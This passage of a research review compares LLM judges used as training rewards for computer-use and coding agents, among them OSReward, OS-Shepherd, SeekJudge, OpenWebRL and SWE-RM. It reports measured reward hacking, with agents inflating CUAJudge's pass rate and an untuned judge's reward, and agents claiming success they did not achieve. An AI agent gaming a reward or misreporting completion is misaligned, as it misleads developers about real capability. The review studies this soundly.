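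The size of a judge's error also depended on the agent. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the Llama agent's success rate by 5 percentage points and the Qwen agent's by 19. This matters in training because the policy keeps changing. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem using 35 coding agents.

### OSReward

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) extended this kind of test to desktop and mobile software. Annotators wrote new tasks for live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families attempted them in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. This left 1,019 runs, of which 440 were successes and 579 were failures. A correct answer counts as a failure if the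 agent guessed it instead of finding it, and the judges' prompt includes the same rule.

A hard set contains 284 of these runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of the 284 are failures. Labels for these runs are the hardest to get right, and a further review of 373 candidates for the set corrected 18 labels.

All 27 judges read the task, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the labels on 89.7% of the full set and 69.7% of the hard set. A program that rejected every run would also score 69.7% on the hard set, but its balanced accuracy, the average of success recall and failure recall, would be 50%, compared with 69.7% for Opus 4.8. The judges' mean accuracy on the hard set was 52%.

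Sun and colleagues describe about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a training reward. Only a few judges come close to it, and a single human annotator might not reach it either. If the unanimous labels are right, the average annotator labeled between 83% and 92% of the runs correctly, depending on how often the reviewers sided with the majority when annotators disagreed.

### Leniency towards false successes

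Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run in which the agent had stopped before reaching the goal.

The table shows the recalls of six judges on the full set. The precision figures are calculated with the formula above, and the last column is for the same recalls with an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time.

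| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | Precision, full set | Precision, 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 85% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 88% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 79.8% | 78% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 70% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 59% | 17% |

Even with Opus 4.8 as the judge, about half of the accepted runs would be failures if the agent seldom succeeds. The share may be higher, because tasks that are hard for the agent may also be hard to judge.

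The paper reports that every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. This can't be true of GPT-5.2, because its recalls imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. GPT-5.2 ranks fifteenth by accuracy but has the highest precision in the table, so it may be a better source of rewards than its rank suggests.

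To find out what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues changed parts of the input. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5 to 7% of verdicts. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen had no consistent effect.

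The researchers conclude that judges rely on the agent's account more than on the screen, so a confident claim of success can fool them. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The text is the judge's only record of everything before the last five screenshots, so removing it also removes evidence. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and kept its actions, accuracy still fell by 1.8 points, so the reasoning helped the judges more often than it misled them. But nobody had trained these agents against the judges, and such training could make the reasoning less honest.

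Judges were worst at catching failures that showed only on the screen, such as a misread value. They caught planning mistakes more easily because these tend to appear in the text. In one run that fooled judges, the task required running `git status`. The agent wrote as if it had finished, but the command never appeared in the terminal.

Judges were less accurate on longer runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs passed 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The final five screenshots often can't confirm what happened earlier, as in the hotel example.

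### Rerunning judges and combining their verdicts

When Sun and colleagues reran judges on the same input with some randomness in the sampling, 6 to 9% of verdicts changed, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. Such changes mostly cancel in a benchmark score, but in training each verdict is the reward for one run, so some runs get a different reward by chance. Longer reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest judge they tried it on and by 0.4 points for the strongest.

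A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because strong judges tend to make mistakes on the same runs. At least one judge was right on 99% of runs, but this is weak evidence that combining judges could help, since one judge that always accepts and another that always rejects would together reach 100%.

A stricter voting rule can make a reward more precise. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,700 judgements by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping only those that matched verified results. They had the model judge each agent run four times and accepted the run only if all four verdicts were positive. They tested this method on AgentRewardBench and on 377 labelled runs from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software.

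| Method | Precision, AgentRewardBench | Success recall | Precision, ScienceBoard | Success recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, one verdict | 64.5% | 83.4% | 41.5% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tuned model, one verdict | 73.5% | 79.0% | 43.7% | 80.1% |
| Four unanimous verdicts | 76.1% | 79.5% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| The same, with mixed image resolutions | 78.9% | 77.4% | 65.7% | 77.9% |
| The same, with the untuned model added | 81.2% | 76.8% | 69.5% | 74.2% |

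Fine-tuning alone improved precision by nine points on AgentRewardBench but only two on ScienceBoard. The paper treats both benchmarks as outside the judge's training domain, but this is doubtful for AgentRewardBench because the training data included runs on WebArena, one of that benchmark's sources. On ScienceBoard, most of the improvement came from repeated judging, which multiplies the compute required. Even then, three in ten of the runs the judge accepted were failures.

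These results are compatible with the weak effect of voting in *OSReward*. A majority vote preserves any leniency the judges share, while requiring unanimity makes the panel stricter.

### OS-Shepherd

The labels for *OSReward* took about 800 hours of human work, and labeling a training set a hundred times larger by hand would have taken far too long. Sun, Cheng and colleagues therefore used strong judges to label the training data for their own judge, OS-Shepherd. Voting can't settle the hard cases, so they left those out. Several judges assessed each run with varying sets of screenshots, and the researchers kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.

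About 85% of the runs passed this filter. The resulting dataset has 96,600 examples from 70,000 runs. Each example includes a rationale from a judge, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro, that agreed with the label. The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, to reproduce the rationales and verdicts. The filter removes disagreements but keeps mistakes that all the judges make, which are common according to the same paper.

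In a second stage, aimed at false successes, the researchers used GRPO to train the judge on about 3,100 runs. Most were false successes that the fine-tuned judge got wrong in its normal setting but sometimes got right when they sampled several verdicts. The reward was 1.0 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for an output in the wrong format. This stage made the judge reject more genuine successes as well as more false ones, and left its overall ability to tell them apart almost unchanged.

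The table compares the results with other judges. The cost is for judging the full set once.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Failure recall, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | $86.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% | $45.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% | $2.02 |
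| GPT-5-mini | 86.1% | 56.3% | 46.5% | 62.8% | $2.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untuned | 85.8% | 58.5% | 43.9% | 67.9% | $7.96 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% | $1.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untuned | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | 55.9% | $1.36 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 64.3% | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untuned | 82.2% | 51.1% | 36.9% | 60.3% | – |

The paper's abstract describes the OS-Shepherd models as matching commercial judges at 30 to 60 times lower cost than the frontier, which combines comparisons with two different groups of judges. On the full set, OS-Shepherd-9B ties with GPT-5-mini and comes within a point of Gemini 3 Flash, but costs only about a third less than either. The 30- to 60-fold saving is relative to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are more accurate by over three points on the full set and by seven to ten points on the hard set.

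For a training run with 51,200 verdicts, Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate a cost of $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and about $4,000 with Opus 4.8. At its average cost per agent run, Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $100. A developer who can host OS-Shepherd-9B also avoids depending on a commercial service, which may matter more than saving about $32 over Gemini 3 Flash.

OS-Shepherd-9B is more accurate on the hard set than any other judge in its price range, but 70% of the runs in that set are failures, which favours strict judges. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both have higher balanced accuracy. OS-Shepherd-9B catches 57.6% of the hard failures, compared with 44.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, but it recognises only 66.3% of the successes, compared with 86.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. That is probably a good trade-off for a reward signal, but it doesn't show that OS-Shepherd-9B is the better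 judge overall.

The improvement over the untuned models is much clearer. Training raised the smaller model's failure recall on the hard set from 14.1% to 57.6%, and its accuracy on the full set slightly exceeds that of an untuned model 44 times its size. But balanced accuracy on the hard set rose by only six points, so much of the gain in recall comes from rejecting more runs. The 35-billion-parameter version gained less from training and ended up close to the smaller one, which suggests the training recipe mattered more than size.

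The OS-Shepherd models remained strict on other benchmarks. They were the best open judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, as measured against the benchmarks' own checking programs. Their training data included no tasks or runs from either benchmark.

### Reading the whole run

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the World State Model, a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads a screenshot from every step rather than just the last few. They distilled it from only 860 GPT-4o judgements, all on tasks in the Chrome browser, and also trained it to describe how the screen changed.

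The untuned Qwen model could not use the extra images. Its precision on AgentRewardBench fell from 64.1% with only the last screenshot to 25.4% with all of them. After distillation from GPT-4o, its precision with all the screenshots was 71.6%, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4o. On office and professional software, which the distilled model had not trained on, its precision was 69.3%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o. But it rejected more real successes than GPT-4o did. On OSWorld, 90.5% of the runs it rejected had really failed, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also a weak standard by now, since it ranked 22nd of the 27 judges in *OSReward*.

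Wan and colleagues tested why extra screenshots can worsen a judge's verdicts. They took 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always included that screenshot. As they added others from the same run, the precision of an untuned 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 56% to 45%, and it accepted slightly more of the successful runs. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop. So at least for this judge, the content of the extra screenshots lowered precision, and it made the judge more lenient.

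Their own judge, SeekJudge-9B, avoids this by first writing a text timeline of the run, then asking questions about one screenshot at a time until it has enough evidence for a verdict. They built it to supply rewards in live training. To test it, they built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 runs in 177 applications. Humans labeled each run as a whole and each of the 5,634 steps in the set. The table gives the results for whole runs. F1 combines precision and success recall, and is high only if both are high.

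| Judge | Precision | Success recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.5, working as an agent in Codex | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, with the CUAJudge method | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2% | 63.4% | 68.4 |

In this outside test, OS-Shepherd-9B is again level with GPT-5-mini and well behind GPT-5.5. SeekJudge-9B has a higher F1 than OS-Shepherd-9B but also accepts more failed runs, so it isn't clearly the better reward.

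The comparison isn't entirely neutral. Wan and colleagues kept the runs that left SeekJudge's teacher models unsure. They also used labels from this benchmark to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's scores into a verdict, though a check with held-out labels gave a similar result. GPT-5.5 also helped find doubtful labels, but people made every correction.

Judging single steps is much harder. SeekJudge-9B found 33.1% of the wrong steps, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were wrong. A version built on much larger models found 43.0% of the wrong steps, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. At this accuracy, rewards for single steps would be very noisy, though in principle they could solve the credit assignment problem in long runs.

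Judges also tend to miss unwanted side effects. Sun, Cheng and colleagues had judges grade successful runs for actions beyond what the user asked for, such as archiving an unrelated email. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7% on a measure where giving every run the same grade scores 50%. Judges would usually give full marks to an agent that completes its task but does minor damage along the way.

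### Results from later in 2026

The newest judges in *OSReward* are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so its figures may understate what the best current judges can do. Later tests show that leniency also depends on the set-up. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), generative judges assessed 292 runs from AgentRewardBench from text alone, with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step. They were strict, with 77 to 89% precision but only 35 to 65% recall of successful runs. A four-billion-parameter model built for quick decisions was more lenient, with 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall. It had the highest F1, at 75.0, but would give an agent more false rewards than the others.

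*CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for computer-use agents, shows that a judge can be very precise in some settings. Annotators rechecked 480 runs that its judge had accepted across 16 applications and found 475 full successes and five partial ones. Of 480 runs that the judge had rejected, 25 had fully succeeded. The applications and tasks were the project's own, so the result may not transfer to unfamiliar software.

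Even the largest models still have practical trouble with long runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could take a whole run of up to hundreds of screenshots in a single request, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors. *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a verifier that also inspects the machine itself when it can, after the agent finishes, to look for evidence that no screenshot captured.

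## Experiments in which agents were trained on a fine-tuned judge

Tests on recorded runs don't measure how an agent responds to a judge, so researchers have to train an agent on the judge's verdicts and then test what it can do. Few have done this with a fine-tuned judge. Yang and colleagues list twelve earlier projects that trained web agents, nine of which used some kind of reward or filter. Of those nine, four relied on fixed rules, three prompted a general model, one mixed several judges, and only WebRL trained a judge for the purpose.

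### Earlier uses of trained judges

WebRL, released in late 2024, trained agents on privately hosted copies of websites, which the agents read as text. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes WebRL's curriculum as self-evolving, because the agents generate new tasks from their earlier runs. These new tasks have no checking programs, so the training needs a judge that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to fine-tune the agent or the reward model. Fine-tuning an agent on a shopping task raised its score on that task by about 4 points but lowered its scores on household tasks by 34 points and on simulated science experiments by 44. When they instead fine-tuned a reward model on the shopping task and had it pick the best of five runs, all three scores rose, by 9, 6 and 16 points respectively.

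Across nine kinds of task, the best reward model raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama agent from 52.7 to 61.5 by choosing among finished runs. An untuned model of the same size, prompted to choose among five runs, got 52.1, no better than letting the agent try once. This is only indirect evidence about training. The best reward model was scalar, and its choices did not change the agent, so the agent had no opportunity to learn what the reward model overrates.

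### A distilled judge in place of GPT-4.1

*OpenWebRL*, published in June 2026, most directly tests whether a small judge can replace a large one. Yang and colleagues started with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads screenshots. They trained it to imitate 412 successful runs by a much larger model, then applied reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. In each iteration, the training program collected runs until it had 48 groups of five runs with mixed rewards. The main agent trained for 90 iterations with up to 15 steps per run, then for 50 more with up to 30. Training used no KL penalty to keep the agent close to the starting model.

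GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards for the main agent. For another agent, the researchers instead used an eight-billion-parameter judge, which they had distilled from 12,500 runs labeled by GPT-4.1. This judge learned to write a rationale as well as a verdict.

The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which removes one way for the agent to earn a reward by persuading the judge. The text record of the run contains only the agent's actions and the browser program's reports on them, which the agent can't write itself. A report might show that a click had no visible effect, or that a field contains different text from what the agent typed. If the record and the screenshots conflict, the judge is prompted to trust the screenshots.

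In one run, the task was to find the five-star dentist closest to a given zip code. The agent searched for dentists, applied the five-star filter and named one 0.2 miles away. The judge rejected the run because the screenshots showed that the website had been searching around a different town, Quincy. A judge that relied on the final answer would probably have accepted the run.

The table shows the success rates on three web benchmarks.

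| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost identical partly by luck, because the agent trained on the distilled judge did 5.2 points worse on WebVoyager and 4.7 points better on DeepShop. WebVoyager has 595 tasks and DeepShop only 150, so if every task counts equally, the agent trained on GPT-4.1 leads by 70.6% to 68.4%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points on WebVoyager and 5.4 on DeepShop. The DeepShop gain could therefore easily be chance, and the WebVoyager loss is borderline significant.

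Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much two agents trained on the same judge would differ, and the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of two or three points. It does show that the distilled judge preserved most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, since both agents improved by about 16 points on average after the imitation stage.

The researchers also trained an agent with Qwen3-VL-8B, an untuned judge with the same number of parameters as the distilled one. The agent's training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate was much lower. This is the project's clearest evidence that fine-tuning the judge matters. The paper shows the effect in training curves but does not describe what the agent did to earn the reward.

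Even with GPT-4.1's verdicts, training went wrong when the algorithm made three passes of updates over each batch of runs instead of the default two. The training reward stayed high, but the success rate peaked early and then declined. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reusing runs that the current agent would no longer produce, and mention over-optimisation as a possible result.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with the distilled judge saves about $545 in fees per training run. Labelling 12,500 runs at the same price per verdict would cost about $160, so the saving would cover the labels within one training run, not counting the cost of hosting the judge. The main training took about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. If an hour costs $4, that comes to $1,200, and GPT-4.1's fees would make up about a third of the combined bill. The saving is useful, particularly for a group that runs many experiments.

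### How far the web results depend on other judges

The distilled judge agreed with its teacher, GPT-4.1, on 89.8% of 500 held-out runs. This measures how closely the judge reproduces GPT-4.1's labels, including the mistaken ones, and Yang and colleagues do not report any human check of those labels.

*Weblica* (2026), another project that trained web agents, did check its judge against human evaluators. The judge, a prompted GPT-4o used as the reward, agreed with them 88% of the time. If GPT-4.1 were right equally often, a student that agreed with it on 89.8% of runs could be right on anywhere from 78% to 98% of them, depending on whether the disagreements fell on the teacher's correct verdicts or its mistakes. If the disagreements were unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, the student would be right about 80% of the time.

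The only comparison with human labels is on AgentRewardBench, where the distilled judge had a precision of 72.8% and a recall of 72.5%, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. A prompted GPT-4o had lower precision (68.1%) but higher recall (80.3%). GPT-4o also had a higher F1 according to the paper's listed scores, although the paper says its own judge had the best recall and F1. The test is somewhat unfair to the distilled judge, because the benchmark's recorded runs lack most of the browser reports it had learned to use.

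Language models also scored the agents on the benchmarks. GPT-4o judged WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini judged Online-Mind2Web. GPT-4.1 produced the scores for the success curves during training, including those that revealed the untuned judge's failure. All three are OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes, so an agent that had learned to get passing scores from GPT-4.1 without completing its tasks might also get them from the other two. Sun and colleagues found that judges also tend to accept incomplete tasks as successes, so the success rates of both agents may be too high. This affects the comparison between the agents only if the scorers wrongly accepted one agent's work more often than the other's.

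Yang and colleagues inspected by hand 100 runs that a judge had marked as failures. About half had failed because of blocked pages, CAPTCHAs and other problems with the websites, and 9% involved an unclear task or a mistaken judge. Because they did not inspect runs marked as successes, they could not find failures that the judge had wrongly accepted.

### Training on a judge instead of a checking program

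Wan and colleagues had a more independent measure. They trained agents on desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The tasks come with programs that check the result, so they could compare their distilled judge, SeekJudge-9B, with the programs it would replace.

They used two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and three sets of tasks, one each for the Chrome browser, the presentation software Impress and the operating system. For each of the six combinations, they trained a separate agent on each of four rewards: the scoring programs' verdicts, SeekJudge's scores, and the verdicts of two other model-based judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. Each training run had no KL penalty and lasted 75 steps, which took about a day on eight A100 chips. The programs also scored all the agents on the test tasks, which should favour the agents trained on the programs' verdicts.

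SeekJudge's reward for a run combines a score for the whole run, $S$, with the average of its scores for the $N$ steps:

$$R = S + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k.$$

A step that completes part of the task gets $s_k = +0.15$, while a false claim of completion gets −0.15. Averaging the step scores prevents an agent from increasing its reward by taking extra steps. GRPO then gives every step the same advantage, as it would with a single verdict.

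The table gives the average test results for each agent. The last two columns show how much the pass rate on the Qwen agent's training runs rose, as scored by the reward model and by the programs.

| Reward | Test success, UI-TARS | Test success, Qwen | Rise according to the reward, points | Rise according to the programs, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 22.9% | 30.2% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
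| SeekJudge-9B | 28.0% | 31.6% | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 7.9 | 5.0 |

The agents trained on SeekJudge completed an average of 29.8% of the test tasks across all six combinations, compared with 26.5% for those trained on the programs. Wan and colleagues used three pairs of repeated runs to estimate a standard error of 1.15 points for this difference, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain it.

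But their estimate doesn't account for chance in the choice of tasks. There were only 23 test tasks for Chrome, 23 for Impress and 12 for the operating system. SeekJudge led in five of the six combinations, but UI-TARS on Impress alone accounts for over 40% of the total gain. The results are also averages over five training checkpoints. The agents trained on the programs improved steadily across those checkpoints, so they might have caught up in a longer run.

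Agents trained on SeekJudge did better on new tasks than agents trained on the programs, which is surprising because the programs also score the test. Overfitting is a likely reason. On the training tasks, the agents trained on the programs succeeded more often, at 51% versus 44% for SeekJudge. Each agent had at most 24 training tasks, few enough for it to learn solutions that don't carry over to new ones.

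SeekJudge's graded scores may also help, but they can't be the whole explanation. For UI-TARS on Impress, training on SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdicts alone led to 35.9% test success, compared with 30.4% for the programs. Graded scores for whole runs led to 33.6%, and adding the step scores led to 38.8%. Differences of two or three points between single training runs are too small to rank these versions.

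SeekJudge got some help from the programs. A small statistical model converts its detailed ratings into the score $S$, and Wan and colleagues fitted that model to about 1,000 runs that the programs had labelled, all on tasks from the same three sets. With a version fitted to other benchmarks instead, UI-TARS still reached 36.5% on Impress. They tried this in only one of the six combinations, so it isn't certain that SeekJudge would match the programs on software that has no such programs.

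CUAJudge gives the best-measured case of reward hacking in these experiments. At the start of training, it passed 7.4 percentage points fewer of the Qwen agent's runs than the programs did, but by the end it passed 17.7 points more. A developer who had tested CUAJudge only on the starting agent's runs would have considered it strict. The gap between SeekJudge and the programs also grew, from 8.2 to 12.4 points. Some of that gap may come from errors in the programs, since people who reviewed disagreements between a program and a strong judge usually agreed with the judge.

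OS-Themis, by contrast, stayed much stricter than the programs throughout. Its agents showed little sign of hacking it, but they learned less than those trained on SeekJudge.

Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage. On the operating-system tasks, this lowered UI-TARS's test success by 10.0 points and raised Qwen's by 10.3 points. Across all tasks, UI-TARS got worse and Qwen hardly changed. SeekJudge's step scores are probably too unreliable for this, since they miss most wrong steps. The large swings in opposite directions also show that a result on 12 tasks is weak evidence.

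### Judges for software agents

Agents that fix bugs can earn rewards from unit tests, so a judge is useful only if it adds something the tests lack. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-RM* that some tests from real projects are too specific or have nothing to do with the reported problem, and that developers seldom check automatically generated tests thoroughly. Pass-or-fail results also don't show when one failed attempt came much closer than another.

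Their judge, SWE-RM, reads an agent's whole run and the resulting code change without running any code. It then answers YES or NO without writing a rationale. If it assigns the probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ to these answers, its score is

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the score is 0.75. SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters but uses about three billion for each token. Its training data consisted of about 100,000 runs by Qwen and Claude agents, with labels from unit tests. Its context window holds 256,000 tokens; a limit of 32,000 would have excluded seven-eighths of the test runs.

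Developers usually test such judges by having them choose the best of several attempts. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a single attempt, and 74.6% when SWE-RM chose from 32 attempts. But Shum and colleagues found that this test does not always predict how well a judge works as a training reward. Two early versions of their judge improved the agent's test results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the two versions as rewards, the agent improved steadily with one, but training collapsed with the other.

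Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, and the first two are correct. One judge scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second judge scores them 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Both judges score the first attempt highest, so both select a correct one. With GRPO, however, the second judge's scores give advantages of +1.50, −1.27, +0.12 and −0.35. The correct second attempt gets the largest penalty, and one of the failed attempts gets a small positive advantage.

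Shum and colleagues measure this property with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. In the example, the AUC is 1 for the judge that separates the two kinds of run and 0.5, no better than chance, for the other. The AUCs of the two early versions of SWE-RM differed by 0.095. Both versions were trained on the same number of runs, but the better one's runs came from several agents and sources, with two successes for every failure, while the worse one's came from a single source, with four failures for every success.

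The AUC is a limited guide to how well a judge will work in GRPO. The researchers calculated it over all 16,000 runs together, so a judge can raise its AUC by recognising which issues are easy. That ability doesn't help in GRPO, which compares only attempts at the same issue.

They also measured calibration, meaning how closely a judge's scores match actual success rates. If only 60% of the runs with scores near 0.9 succeeded, the judge would be overconfident by 0.3 at that level. The calibration error is the average size of such gaps:

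$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\big|,$$

where the runs fall into ten ranges by score and $n_m$ of the $n$ runs are in range $m$. The early version that trained well had about a third of the other version's calibration error.

The case for calibration is weaker than the case for ranking. The paper's mathematical argument that a calibrated judge gives the same update on average as the true labels is invalid. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, a judge that scores every run 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but gives the agent nothing to learn from. GRPO also removes some calibration errors, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. In both of the paper's training comparisons, the poorly calibrated judge was also worse at ranking, so the experiments can't separate the effects of calibration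 and ranking.

For the main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM with unit tests. A run that passes the tests earns $1 + r$, a finished run that fails them earns $r$, and an unfinished run earns $r - 0.5$. Because SWE-RM's score $r$ lies between 0 and 1, a failed run can never earn more than one that passes. This limits the damage from the judge's mistakes, although an unfinished run can still earn more than a finished one that failed the tests. If all the attempts at an issue fail the tests, the agent can still learn from the judge's scores, but it can also learn from any errors in them.

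The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits changes to the probability of a whole run, with 16 runs per task. The table shows the results after training with each reward.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
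| SWE-RM only | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly trained judge only | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Adding SWE-RM to the tests improved results on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents solved 15 more issues out of 500, a gain that could be due to chance. Improvement on all five benchmarks is stronger evidence, but the results all come from the same trained agents, so one lucky training run could have raised them all.

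On the four other benchmarks, the agent trained only on SWE-RM did about as well as the one trained on tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it learned faster at first but made less progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores. The poorly trained judge had learned from only 5,000 runs, all from one source. Its agent solved about half to two thirds as many problems as the one trained on tests, a loss far larger than the gain from a good judge.

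A judge can also assess how an agent works while tests determine whether it succeeds. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, note that tests don't reward good habits in a run that fails because of one late mistake. Tests also don't discourage an agent from repeatedly opening files that don't exist, as long as it recovers.

In their method, the agent proposes several possible actions at each step. A generative reward model scores each proposal from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria, and the agent carries out the best one. The criteria are whether the action follows a sensible workflow (which includes writing a script that reproduces the bug), how much useful information it will produce, whether it advances a strategy, and whether it avoids errors. A variant compares stretches of five or seven steps after the agent has carried them out, and continues from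 the best. The researchers kept only runs that passed the unit tests at the end, and fine-tuned the agent to imitate 500 of those runs.

The agent, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Imitating runs selected only by unit tests raised its score to 36.6%. With the judge choosing from three actions at each step, the score rose to 39.3%, and with five to 42.6%. The variant with longer stretches scored just over 40%. With five actions, the share of runs containing an avoidable error fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and the average run was three steps shorter.

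The judge also helped an agent that was better than the judge at fixing bugs. The agent initially solved 48.0% of the issues, while the judge could solve only 43%. Training the agent on runs filtered only by tests lowered its score to 46.8%, but training that also used the judge raised it to 50.6%. Unlike most judges, this one had the correct code change in its prompt, so it could favour actions that led towards the right file. The experiments do not show how much of the gain came from seeing the correct change and how much from the rubric.

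The study used a generative reward model but provides little evidence about small fine-tuned judges. Its judge, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-thinking, was prompted to judge, without fine-tuning on runs by software agents. The study used the verdicts to select examples for one round of imitation learning, so the agent did not have repeated chances to adapt to the judge's mistakes.

### Comparing the studies

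The studies differ in what the judge replaced and in who checked the results.

| Study | Judge | Role in the experiment | Who or what measured success | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuned scalar model | Chose the best of several runs | The task environments | Agent not trained on the judge |
| Yang and colleagues | Distilled, 8 billion parameters | Replaced GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o and o4-mini | 90 iterations, then 50 with longer runs for the main agent |
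| Wan and colleagues | Distilled, 9 billion parameters | Replaced checking programs | Checking programs | 75 steps |
| Shum and colleagues | Fine-tuned, 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | Replaced or supplemented unit tests | Unit tests | 16 runs per task in each update |
| Huang and colleagues | Large prompted model | Chose actions, alongside unit tests | Unit tests | One round of imitation on 500 runs |

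Yang and colleagues most directly test whether a proprietary judge can be replaced, but their measure of success is the weakest because it relies on other judges. Wan and colleagues and Shum and colleagues measured success with programs, whose results an agent can't influence with a confident report. Their experiments are stronger evidence that training on a small judge improves agents, but neither study compares this with training on a leading proprietary model. No study had people grade the trained agents' runs, which would be the most useful addition to the *OpenWebRL* comparison.

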